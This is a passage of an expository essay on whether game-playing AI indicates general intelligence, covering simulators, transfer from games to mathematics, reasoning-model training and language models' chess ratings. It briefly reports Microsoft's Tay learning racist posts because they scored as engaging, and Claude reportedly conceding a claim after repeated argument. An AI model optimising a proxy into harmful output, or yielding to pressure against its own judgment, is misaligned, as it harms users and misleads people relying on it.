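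A game like Generals.io can be simulated quickly and exactly. Its simulator runs more than 40 million turns a second on one graphics processor. When Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 real games in it, the simulator matched the official game on every square at every turn. A simulated shop might be useful, but it could not match the behavior of every customer in 10,000 real shops. The researchers also helped the game-playing program get started. A player that moves at random almost never captures a distant base, so they put the two bases close together at first and moved them apart as the program improved.

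Roitblat goes further, writing that when AI succeeds at an ill-structured problem, a person has usually turned it into a well-structured one beforehand, and that solving the simplified problem may not solve the original. He cites a medical study that compared the diagnoses of a language model working alone with those of doctors, some of whom could use the same model. The researchers had spent a long time refining their instructions for the model, while the doctors wrote their own in minutes. Roitblat attributes the difference in results to the people who wrote the better instructions.

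He goes too far in concluding that the machine's only contribution is to adjust parameters. By that standard a pupil contributes little at school, since other people provide the teachers, the books and the exams. AlphaZero's entire knowledge of good chess came from adjusting parameters. But the pupil will later have to decide what is worth doing without an exam to aim for, which no game program has had to do.

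### Turning work into games

One could reply that people can build simulators and scoring systems for more and more kinds of work. Quanta's 2018 article predicted this, because faster hardware would give engineers a reason to pose more problems as games. It mentioned Foldit, an online game in which hundreds of thousands of people had folded proteins for points since 2008. Computer programs and mathematical proofs suit this approach particularly well because a machine can check many of them, and developers now use such checks to train language models.

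The drop in cost from DeepNash to Ataraxos supports the reply. Once a game exists, a small university team can train a superhuman player for it in under two weeks, so much of the remaining expense is in making the game.

Building a simulator and a score can be hard in two ways. The simulator may not match the real world. Finn said simulated physics helps a robot arm begin learning but leaves out details of touch that matter for screwing on a bottle cap. Better simulators and some real practice can reduce that problem. The score may also fail to measure what people want, and more computing does not help with that. Domingos's example was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to engage people. Tay learned to post racist insults because they were very engaging, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day.

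The disagreement is therefore about who structures the problem. If people have to design every simulator and choose every score, machines will take over work one project at a time, and general AI could still be far away after a long series of superhuman programs. Roitblat's distinction would no longer separate machines from people if a machine could do this structuring itself. General-purpose models can already write simulators, which are ordinary computer programs. A harder test would be to give a model a vague complaint, such as that a shop is losing customers, and let it decide what to measure and what to try. The owner, who did not choose the measure, would then judge whether the shop was better off.

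## Does what is learned in games carry over to other work?

The networks in Ataraxos, the Stratego program, can play only Stratego. But games might still help indirectly with other work. Learning chess could make a child better at mathematics, and practising games could do the same for a language model, which can attempt both games and mathematics. Psychologists call it transfer when learning one task improves performance at another. Researchers can also use the method behind a winning program to train a new program for something else.

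### People who play chess

If playing chess well required a great deal of general intelligence, strong players should score much higher than weak ones on intelligence tests. *The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) checked this by pooling 19 studies with 1,779 participants. It expressed the link as a correlation, which is 0 when two measures are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly.

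| Ability | Correlation with chess skill |
|---|---|
| Short-term memory | 0.25 |
| Fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) | 0.24 |
| Processing speed | 0.24 |
| Knowledge and comprehension | 0.22 |
| Fluid reasoning, players under 18 | 0.32 |
| Fluid reasoning, adults | 0.11 |

The correlations between chess skill and the four abilities average 0.24. A player whose chess is one standard deviation better than average should score about 0.24 standard deviations above average on tests of these abilities, which is less than four points on an IQ scale. About 6% of the variation in chess skill, the square of the correlation, is associated with variation in ability. The correlation was strongest for tests that used numbers (0.35) and weakest for tests of spatial ability (0.13), although several researchers had expected players to need spatial ability to picture moves.

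Across six results, the correlation between full IQ test scores and playing skill averaged only 0.10, mainly because, in one group of elite young players, those with higher IQs tended to play worse. Without that group, the average is 0.24.

These figures may understate how much intelligence helps. A study of only strong players will find a weak link between intelligence and skill even if intelligence helped all of them become strong. Burgoyne and colleagues also could not separate age from skill, because all the adults had rankings and most of the children did not. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reports that chess players as a group score about half a standard deviation above other people, but among people who already play, a chess rating is a fairly poor guide to anything else.

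A correlation between chess and intelligence does not show that chess makes anyone cleverer, since clever children may be more likely to take it up. There is some reason to hope that it does, however. *Your move*, a study of chess and mathematics scores, cites Berkman's argument that chess should help in mathematics lessons because players use coordinates, calculate continually and learn to anticipate consequences.

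Sala and Gobet pooled experiments in which some children had chess lessons and others did not. The chess pupils finished 0.34 standard deviations ahead overall, with 0.38 for mathematics and 0.25 for literacy. But the other children usually carried on as normal, so they also missed the excitement of a new activity and the expectation that it would do them good. Only one chess study gave the comparison group something else new to do, and there the advantage was 0.10. Researchers have tested music lessons this way far more often. The advantage for music pupils was 0.25 over children who did nothing special and 0.03 over children who did another activity.

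The largest chess trial took place in England in the 2013–14 school year, with 100 schools and 4,009 pupils, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Chess in Primary Schools*. Researchers assigned whole schools at random, as recorded in the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Chess in schools and community*. In the chess schools, experienced players gave children aged nine and ten 30 hours of lessons, mostly in place of subjects such as music or physical education. The pupils sat national tests a year after the lessons ended. Jerrim, Macmillan and colleagues (2017), in *Does teaching children how to play cognitively demanding games improve their educational attainment?*, found no evidence of an effect on mathematics, reading or science.

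Thirty hours is not much, and a small gain could have faded within a year, so the trial does not show what a decade of serious study would do. But earlier work had suggested that 25 to 30 hours was about enough to see a benefit, and this trial was much larger than the studies on which that suggestion was based.

Sala and Gobet explain the failure with an old theory that learning transfers to the extent that two tasks share elements. For example, someone who can drive one car can drive another. A chess master's skill rests largely on tens of thousands of remembered patterns of pieces, which don't help with fractions.

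### Language models that practise games

Language models allow a cleaner experiment, because researchers can copy a model exactly, train one copy on games and leave the other alone. Liu, Yu and colleagues did this with several small models in *SPIRAL* (2025). Each model played both sides of tic-tac-toe, a bargaining game and Kuhn poker, which uses three cards. It wrote out its reasoning before every move, and the result of the game decided its reward. Training included no mathematics problems. The researchers then gave the models eight tests, six of them in mathematics. For comparison, they also trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model.

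| Starting model | Training before the games | Before | After self-play | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Continuing text | 34.0% | 44.5% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Continuing text | 39.5% | 49.6% | 46.1% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | Continuing text | 25.8% | 33.8% | 27.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Also following instructions | 23.9% | 25.9% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Also reasoning about problems | 60.4% | 61.8% | 58.3% |

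A gain of ten points from such simple games is surprising. Other researchers had found that some Qwen models improve at mathematics even when the rewards are random, so Liu and colleagues also trained a copy against an opponent that moved at random. That copy did not improve. They then used another language model to look for habits of reasoning in the games and mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model worked through cases one at a time in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. In poker this meant considering a fold, then a call, and in mathematics it meant trying n = 0, then n = 1, and so on. Calculating expected values carried over less, appearing in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, presumably because fewer mathematics problems call for it.

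The table suggests that self-play mostly improved the models' use of abilities they already had. The three models that had only been trained to continue text gained between 8 and 10.5 points, while the two with further training gained 2.0 and 1.4. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 43.4%, achieving nine-tenths of the full gain, yet a game with three cards is unlikely to have taught it that much mathematics. Even at games, the ordinary instruction-following version of the same model won 57.6% of the time against one of Google's models, nearly as often as the version trained by self-play (59.5%).

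*Play to Generalize* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can read images as well as text, on Snake, in which a player steers a growing snake towards apples, and on a puzzle about how far an object has turned between two pictures. The model's score on mathematics problems with images rose from 47.7% to 50.6%, slightly above the score of a version trained on mathematics. Its geometry score rose from 44.8% to 57.1%. Its score on arithmetic about pictures of blocks rose most, from 54.9% to 81.7%, but versions that other teams had trained on ordinary reasoning problems scored between 65% and 83% on the same test, so games were not needed for that gain.

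Xie and colleagues also trained a copy of the model on Snake with randomly chosen moves marked as correct. It barely improved on average, so the model did need real feedback from the game. It also benefited from mathematical hints in the Snake instructions that had little to do with playing, such as finding the nearest apple by adding the horizontal and vertical distances. Practice at Snake alone raised the mathematics score by 1.7 points with the hints and by 0.3 without them.

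Training on chess itself has produced weaker results. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, trained three small models on 19,200 positions from chess puzzles, using a strong chess network to grade every move. The models plateaued at solving 25–30% of new puzzles, whereas players rated 1800 solve about two-thirds. The researchers attributed this to the models' lack of chess knowledge. Before training, none of the models could work out the position after a few moves, and without a list of legal moves they learned nothing useful. Adding 1,000 examples of a better model's reasoning did not help either.

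A follow-up supports that explanation. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained a model of similar size on a large amount of chess data before letting it practise for reward. The model then beat a much larger open model on several chess tests. However, versions trained on single best moves often wrote reasoning that did not match the move they chose. If a model's written reasoning does not produce its moves, the model probably has little reasoning to apply to other work.

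Other work tries to isolate what transfers. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a seven-billion-parameter model that practised only logic puzzles, after which the share of very hard mathematics problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. This is a large gain, although someone would still have to identify a correct attempt among the 32. *Stratagem* (2026) points out that a reward for winning reinforces tricks that work in one game as much as reasoning that works anywhere. It therefore adds a reward for abstract reasoning and reports substantial gains in mathematics and programming, though the model is then no longer learning from the game's score alone.

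These experiments also need a comparison group, like the children who did another activity. *GlyphBench* (2026) compares copies of one model that practised games, mathematics and code, and gives them all the same reasoning problems. *GameSmith* (2026) includes a copy that is given the games and the required answer format without the reasoning. Without such comparisons, it is hard to tell whether games teach anything special or whether any practice at step-by-step reasoning would work as well.

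Three-card poker helped a language model while 30 hours of chess did nothing for children, probably because the model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics but had little practice in working through a problem before answering. Games gave it that practice, which the children already got in their mathematics lessons, so chess had less to add.

### Proofs and programs as games

DeepMind has reused AlphaZero's combination of a network, search and a final score in several other fields. Each time, the researchers had to describe the new problem as a single-player game.

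| Program | Position | Move | Win |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, at chess | The board | A legal chess move | Checkmate |
| AlphaTensor | A block of numbers standing for the work still to do | Subtract a simple block, at the cost of one multiplication | Only zeros left, after as few moves as possible |
| AlphaDev | The program so far and the contents of memory | Add one instruction | Correct output from a short, fast program |
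| AlphaProof | The statements still to prove | One step of a proof | Nothing left to prove |

AlphaTensor, which DeepMind presented in *Nature* in 2022, treated the search for quicker ways to multiply matrices, the tables of numbers behind computer graphics and neural networks, as a game. The textbook method needs eight multiplications for two 2-by-2 matrices. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, and applying his method twice multiplies 4-by-4 matrices with 49. AlphaTensor found a way with 47, though only for arithmetic in which every number is 0 or 1. Some versions of its game have more than 10^33 possible moves at each turn, far more than Go. The designers created training examples with little computation by adding simple blocks together at random, so they already knew how to break each result into its parts.

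In 2023, AlphaDev found a way to sort three numbers with 17 machine instructions instead of 18, and engineers added its routines to a widely used library for the programming language C++.

AlphaProof works in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Suppose the program has to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. That statement is the opening position. A first move might write the numbers as 2m and 2n, which leaves the program to prove that 2m + 2n is even. A second move rewrites the sum as 2(m + n). Lean accepts that this is even, and the program wins because nothing is left to prove. If a move doesn't follow from the position, Lean rejects it, as a chess program rejects an illegal move.

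A chess program can learn by playing against itself, so its opponent improves as it does. Proving theorems involves no opponent, so AlphaProof needed a supply of problems of suitable difficulty. DeepMind used a language model to turn about a million problems written in ordinary language into some 80 million statements in Lean. When AlphaProof met a hard problem, it could also practise on variations of that problem. In July 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, and a separate geometry program solved a fourth. Their combined score was one point short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean for the programs, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants get nine hours.

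The preparation for these games differed. AlphaTensor's game covers one kind of calculation, and mathematicians had worked out long before how to describe it in terms of such blocks. Lean can express most of mathematics, so a single set of rules covers an enormous range of problems. But AlphaProof also depended on starting its network as a language model trained on large amounts of code and mathematics, which AlphaZero did not need.

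### Training on answers that a computer can check

The published methods for training general-purpose models to reason are simpler than AlphaProof's. The approach became prominent after OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own version in January 2025. In outline it has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, each with its reasoning.
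2. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the code the model has written. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0.
3. The trainer subtracts the group's average reward from the reward for each answer.
4. The model's parameters change so that answers with a positive difference become more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The average is 0.25, so each right answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. In mathematical terms, an answer changes the parameters in proportion to

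(R − b) × ∇ log p

where R is the reward, b is the average, p is the probability the model gave to that answer, and ∇ log p is the direction of change that raises p fastest.

Much of this comes from outside games. The formula is a version of a general learning rule that the computer scientist Ronald Williams published in 1992. The transformer, the type of network used in most language models, came from research on translation. The models' knowledge comes from predicting text, and Hwang and colleagues' chess experiment suggests that reward cannot easily make up for missing knowledge.

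Reasoning models are trained in a similar order to AlphaGo. ITPro's *‘A definitive preview of the AI era’* describes how AlphaGo first learned how people typically play and then improved by playing against versions of itself. A reasoning model likewise imitates human writing first and then practises to improve a score. AlphaZero's training is less similar because it used no human examples. DeepSeek tried the kind of tree search that AlphaGo and AlphaZero use, but reported that it did not work well for language, partly because a text can continue in many more ways than a game of chess.

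Game research has also contributed people and tools to other work. Noam Brown, who co-created Libratus and Pluribus, joined OpenAI in 2023 to make such methods more general, and worked on o1. Researchers used Atari games and simulated robots for the first tests of several techniques that are now standard for training language models with rewards. Games can therefore be useful for developing methods even when no program beats a champion.

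Hassabis goes further in his anniversary essay on AlphaGo, writing that Google's latest Gemini models use "some of the techniques" that AlphaGo and AlphaZero pioneered. He runs the company that built all three, so he has an interest in presenting them as one line of progress. He is also in a position to know, and nothing in the published methods contradicts him. But these techniques could account for a large or small part of Gemini's training.

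Practice on checkable problems seems, in turn, to help with games. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 language models at chess against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. Models with reasoning training won 45.4% of their games on average, and the others won 0.7%. Much of the difference came from how well the models followed instructions. Those without reasoning training lost 72% of their games because they failed to choose a valid action or complete a move, compared with 24% for the rest. The two groups also differed in other ways, such as size and age, so reasoning training may not explain the whole gap.

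### The mathematical results of 2026

Someone who thinks the game victories mattered can now cite much greater achievements than a shorter sorting program. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, with Claude, the company's general-purpose AI. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results.

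The argument that games contributed to later AI concerns a specific training method, imitation followed by practice. A model that only imitates text has no obvious reason to do better than the people who wrote it. AlphaGo first imitated people and then surpassed them by practising for a final score, which was good evidence that the combination could work. When mathematicians got a machine that could go beyond the published literature, its makers had probably used the same combination.

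Even so, success in mathematics may not show that AI can go beyond game-like problems. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* reports that the games researcher Julian Togelius and his colleagues describe programming as a kind of game, with clear rules, well-defined goals and immediate feedback from tests. They think AI has mastered it for that reason, and because there is so much code to learn from. Formal mathematics fits the description even better. A sceptic who thinks machines surpass people wherever there are fixed rules, a place to practise and a score has no reason to be surprised that AI can write a proof in Lean.

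Being able to check answers easily also helps after training. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released that month came from a model given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model solved or made progress on 372 of the problems. A success rate below one in ten is excellent for open problems, particularly when a computer can help sort the good proofs from the bad.

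Still, these results are broader than the sceptic's description suggests. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a smaller share of AI results than of human results over the past decade. A method descended from games might be expected to do best at counterexamples, because a long search ends in something easy to check. Claude also handles ordinary requests in plain language, which no descendant of AlphaZero could do by search and self-play alone. That breadth came mainly from language training. In 2025, a year after AlphaProof, general-purpose models from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by reading the problems and writing their proofs in ordinary language.

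Techniques from AlphaGo and its successors have therefore spread to other work, though language training probably contributed more to the results of 2026. Little carried over from Deep Blue, since none of the systems behind those results uses its chess chips or its thousands of hand-made features. Laboratories publish too little about how they train their best models for outsiders to divide the credit more exactly.

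Some leading mathematicians disagree with the AI laboratories about what counts as success in mathematics. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other holders of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the field, accepted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that AI can solve major problems, but they called solving problems a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but nobody has a comparable way to check whether it has helped people to understand anything, so a model cannot yet practise for that as AlphaZero practised for checkmate.

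## How well do general-purpose models play chess?

If chess skill tracked general ability, the most general systems should play chess well. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scores 98% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and has helped to solve long-standing open problems. But it plays chess about as well as an ordinary club player, and a chess engine on a phone would beat it easily.

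### Chess as text

To test a language model at chess, a program describes the position in text, and the model replies with a move in text. The program usually uses Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), which describes the board row by row, with letters for pieces and numbers for runs of empty squares. After White opens by advancing the king's pawn, White's second row reads PPPP1PPP, meaning four pawns, one empty square and three pawns. The model might answer e7e5, which moves the piece on square e7 to e5.

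Squares that touch on the board can be far apart in this text. To check whether a bishop's path is clear, the model has to work out which characters stand for the squares along the diagonal. A chess engine stores the board exactly and picks from the moves the rules allow, so it never plays an illegal one. A language model builds its answer from fragments of text, and nothing in that process stops it from moving a bishop through a pawn. Reasoning models write out their working first, which lets them list the pieces and check a move before choosing it.

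A model's results also depend heavily on the harness, the software that shows it the task, stores its notes and carries out its actions. One harness may list the legal moves and let the game continue after an illegal one, while another gives only the position and ends the game at the first illegal move.

### Ratings in late 2026

The website *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* covers more than 130 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The models play one another and several programs of known strength, and the ratings follow the scale of the chess site Lichess, which runs higher than FIDE's. The harness shows each model the position, the earlier moves and its own earlier reasoning. A model that tries an illegal move gets one more attempt, and loses the game if that is illegal too. These were some of the ratings in mid-November 2026:

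| Model and reasoning setting | Rating (95% range) | Estimated FIDE rating | Games | Moves legal at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 2243 (2038–2449) | 2132 | 13 | 99.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 1996 (1895–2096) | 1763 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 1867 (1637–2098) | 1652 | 11 | 98.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct (2023), no reasoning | 1643 (1545–1741) | None given | 118 | 99.6% |
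| GPT-5.5 (April 2026), high | 378 (258–498) | None given | 38 | 97.2% |
| Program that moves at random | 400 (fixed) | None given | 2,003 | 100% |

On this evidence, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon plays at the level of a strong club player, about 370 points below the rating a grandmaster needs. Thirteen games are too few to rate it precisely. The site's maker also expects the models to do worse against people, who are better at finding a weakness and exploiting it repeatedly.

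Illegal moves have become rare but not negligible. If each of GPT-6 Astra's attempts is legal 99.5% of the time, independently of the others, it has an 82% chance (0.995^40) of getting through a 40-move game without an illegal attempt. For Claude Fable 5.2, the chance is 48%. After an illegal attempt, the second attempt is usually legal and the game continues.

Models have improved a great deal since August 2025, when Kaggle, a data-science platform that Google owns, opened Game Arena. Models there play one another from text alone, without tools. Eight took part in a knockout exhibition, and Pinhata (2025) reported in *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1* that all four first-round matches ended 4–0. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 in the final, where Grok repeatedly lost its queen, according to Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT beats Grok in AI chess final, Gemini finishes third*.

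A short knockout gives little evidence of the models' strength, so Kaggle based its ranking on at least 40 matches between each pair of models. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* gives estimated human ratings of 1686 for o3 and 1395 for Grok 4. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the table. Kelly notes that their written reasoning refers to familiar ideas such as pawn structure and king safety, and that they rely on pattern recognition, whereas Stockfish calculates.

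*ChessArena* (2026) tested 13 models in more than 800 games, and none could beat Maia-1100, a program that plays like a human amateur. In the November ranking, 20 model settings placed above Maia-1100.

### One model, two very different ratings

These ratings depend heavily on who does the testing. *ChessBench* (2026), a summary by Anthropic's Claude of results from the test site of the same name, lists the site's five highest-rated models in July 2026. The table compares their ratings with those of each model's best setting in the Lichess-scale ranking.

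| Model | ChessBench | Lichess-scale ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1149 | 2178 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1119 | 523 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1100 | 1889 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1029 | 1148 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1015 | 2018 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro leads GPT-5.5 by 30 points on one site and by more than 1,600 on the other. Different scales can't explain this, because if one site gave every model a higher rating by the same amount, the gaps between models would stay the same. A language model's chess rating therefore depends on both the model and its harness. An engine's rating also depends on its hardware and time limit, but not on how the board is described to it.

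Kolasani and colleagues measured the effect of the harness. In their standard version, a model must request the board and the legal moves through separate commands. OpenAI's o4-mini, set to reason briefly, scored 73% in this version against an opponent that moved at random. It scored 97% when the harness included the board and legal moves in the prompt, so that it only had to choose a move. Describing the board in FEN instead of as a diagram of chess symbols also raised the score, to 95%. Without the legal moves, xAI's Grok 3 Mini fell from 63% to 37%, while o4-mini fell only from 95% to 87%. Each figure comes from 30 games, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

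Even with access to a list of legal moves, the models of 2025 were weak players. Kolasani and colleagues rated o3, at its low reasoning setting, 758 on Chess.com's scale, where the average player is rated 611. It scored 72% against an engine level rated 750 and 3% against one rated 1375.

More reasoning time can matter as much as the choice of model. In the Lichess-scale ranking, Gemini 3 Pro is rated 623 at its medium reasoning setting and 1963 at its high one, while the cost of a game rises from $0.26 to $2.19. But GPT-5.5 does not consistently improve with extra reasoning. Some people who build harnesses blame weak results on the testers. *A Harness for LLM Chess* says models are terrible at chess "mostly because we're prompting them badly", and its harness adds memory and enforces legal moves.

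### Do models keep track of the board?

The ChessBench summary instead says that models play badly because they lose track of where the pieces are. Its main evidence is that giving Claude Opus a list of legal moves raised its share of legal moves from 8% to 73%.

That result is less decisive than the summary suggests. A model given the list only has to copy an entry, so the remaining 27% of failures must have some other cause, such as misunderstanding the instructions or the required format. The starting figure of 8% is also odd, since every version of Claude Opus in the Lichess-scale ranking makes a legal first attempt at least 85% of the time. Illegal moves don't fully explain weak play either. GPT-5.4 broke the rules least often on ChessBench, but its rating was 120 points below that of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

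Claude's agreement with the diagnosis is weak evidence for it. The blogger who published the summary, jonathan (2026), says in *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* that Claude resisted the claim at first and gave in after repeated argument.

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) ran a better test in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*. They reasoned that a model should do worse on unfamiliar boards if it relies on memory, but not if it knows the rules. They tested models on three kinds of positions, with 500 of each, and set the models to reason as little as possible.

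| Positions | Illegal moves, Gemini 3 Flash | Illegal moves, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Openings found at least 1,000 times in a database of master games | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Ten random moves by each side, not in the database | 8.2% | 17.0% |
| Pieces scattered at random | 51.6% | 72.0% |

The rise is strong evidence that these models, when they answer quickly, do not apply one general rule for legality. But part of the rise may have other causes. A player in check has few legal moves, and scattered pieces probably give check far more often than pieces in a normal opening. The study also counted badly written moves as illegal, and these made up 14% of Claude's answers overall. Pleiss and colleagues did not test human players on the same positions. People who had to read scattered pieces from a line of letters, without a board, would presumably make some illegal moves too.

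Reasoning considerably improved GPT-5's moves. The study measured the quality of a move in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn lost compared with the engine's choice, and counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. With moderate instead of minimal reasoning, GPT-5's average loss fell from about 51 to 12 in the familiar openings and from about 850 to 299 in the scattered positions. Losing 299 centipawns, or about three pawns, on an average move is still very poor play. Pleiss and colleagues stress that the loss fell by a larger percentage in the familiar openings (77%, against 65% in the scattered positions) and suggest that reasoning mostly makes better use of memory. That seems too strong, since reasoning saved far more centipawns per move in the scattered positions, where memory could help least.

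*CHESSQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) uses 3,500 questions to test knowledge of the rules separately from other parts of chess. GPT-5 answered 79.3% correctly with reasoning and 44.0% without. With reasoning, it got 97% of the questions on basic rules right, including listing legal moves and giving the position after up to 15 half-moves. It got only 40% right on questions about how far ahead one side was, where guessing among the five options would give 20%.

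So by 2025 a reasoning model could follow the board fairly well but had more trouble judging positions. Wen and colleagues still found answers in which GPT-5 misplaced a knight or invented a piece, and scores improved when the prompt listed where every piece stood. In other answers, GPT-5 analyzed the position correctly but then gave a different move from the one its analysis supported.

### Does chess improve along with other abilities?

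When models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, statisticians can summarise much of the variation in scores with a single number, called a common factor. Psychologists do the same with intelligence tests. The research group Epoch AI publishes a Capabilities Index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Such an index can be useful even if no single ability explains the scores, because a laboratory that adds computing power and training data usually improves its model at many things.

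Chess seems to share in this general improvement, but loosely. Kolasani and colleagues found a moderate positive correlation between models' scores on their chess test and on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming. In the Lichess-scale ranking, Google's best Pro models went from 345 for Gemini 2.5 to 1963 for Gemini 3 and 2178 for Gemini 3.1. OpenAI's models took a less regular path:

| Model, best listed setting | Release | Rating |
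|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1085 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 1430 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 1072 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 1148 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 523 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 1587 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 1996 |

These ratings are not good evidence that GPT-5.5 was a less capable model than GPT-5. A model's chess rating also seems to depend on which company made it. Google made all nine of the highest-rated model settings, and its cheap Gemini 3.5 Flash is level with GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks below both at chess, although *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) reported that it had set a new record on the Capabilities Index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra. The ranges for the three models' chess ratings overlap, so their order could change with more games, but chess does not rank the leading models the way the index does.

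Puzzles give a cleaner measure than whole games because a model chooses one move and can't forfeit a good position later. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) has 100 positions, each with a single best move. A program generated them from simulated games, so no model could have read the answers beforehand. In December 2025 the best model solved fewer than 40%. Five people each tried 20 of the puzzles, and the best two solved 75%. But players rated 2265 and 1700 scored almost the same, 50% and 47%, so 20 puzzles are too few to measure one person's skill well.

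Epoch AI includes the test because it plausibly measures planning and spatial reasoning, but says that "the broader significance of chess is low". A chess score can add a little to what other benchmarks show about a general-purpose model, much as it does for a person, but it would be a poor substitute for those benchmarks.

### What follows from the split

Stockfish's rating has passed 3700, according to Chessdom, but it can only choose chess moves. GPT-6 Astra can help with research mathematics and plays chess at perhaps 1760. Together they show that great skill at chess is neither necessary nor sufficient for a machine to have a good deal of general ability.

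Playing worse than Stockfish doesn't show that a model lacks general intelligence. Every human plays worse than Stockfish, and most people would also lose to GPT-6 Astra. Nobody would consider a mathematician narrow for having a chess rating of 1760. Illegal moves are stronger evidence against a model, because a person who has learned the rules and can see the board seldom makes one, and applying known rules to new cases matters in most kinds of work. This objection was much stronger against the models of 2024 than it is against the models that now make legal moves more than 99% of the time.

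Defenders of general-purpose models can also point out that the tests forbid tools. Given a computer, a model could download Stockfish, give it each position and play better than any person. It could also write its own engine, since a basic search with an evaluation function takes only a few hundred lines of code.

This completely answers the complaint for someone who just wants good chess moves. But running Stockfish shows only that the model can find and use the right program, which is a valuable general skill. The 3700 rating is still Stockfish's. Writing an engine is more impressive, because the model has to turn the rules into a working program, though it can draw on many published examples. In both cases the model benefits from how well chess suits computers. A model asked to rescue a failing shop could write a program to analyse the sales, but it could not download one that chooses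 the best next step.

Another defence is that the models lack training on chess rather than underlying ability. After Grok 4's defeat, Elon Musk, who heads xAI, said that the company had "spent almost no effort on chess". GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a 2023 model that does no reasoning, supports the idea. It is far behind current models at almost everything else, but its chess rating of 1643 is higher than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. It probably saw many game records in training and is good at continuing them. The ordinary GPT-3.5 Turbo has a rating of −500.

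Deliberate training also improves models' chess. *ChessArena* reports that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, came close to much larger reasoning models after training on chess. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on 10 million games in which Stockfish had scored the moves. The largest had only 270 million parameters, but it learned to judge moves in new positions quite accurately. So the transformer architecture, which most language models use, doesn't prevent a model from playing chess well.

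Needing special training for each new task is weak evidence that a model isn't general, because people need it too. General-purpose models have already read more about chess than anyone could in a lifetime, but a person who had read every chess book without playing a game would probably play badly. The amount of practice needed is stronger evidence. A person can play legal and fairly sensible chess after a few dozen games, while the networks that Ruoss and colleagues trained learned from millions.

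If training explains much of the difference between models, a chess score partly measures how much attention a company has paid to chess. Epoch AI has tried to avoid this problem with a second set of 100 puzzles, *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026). They come from a variant of a well-known game, and Epoch AI keeps the variant secret so that no laboratory can prepare for it.

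## Are unfamiliar games a better test?

Epoch AI's secret puzzles are based on the idea that if practice can raise a score at a known game without improving anything else, testers should use a game the system has never encountered. A machine that worked out an unfamiliar game in ten minutes would do something neither Deep Blue nor AlphaZero could. Researchers proposed such tests long before language models could attempt them, and two large tests produced results in 2026.

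### A sum over all environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the idea its most general form in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define an agent's intelligence as its success across every environment that a computer could simulate, with simple environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The terms are:

- π is the agent, meaning its way of choosing an action from everything it has observed so far.
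- μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game, which takes in actions and gives back observations and rewards. The sum runs over all of them.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
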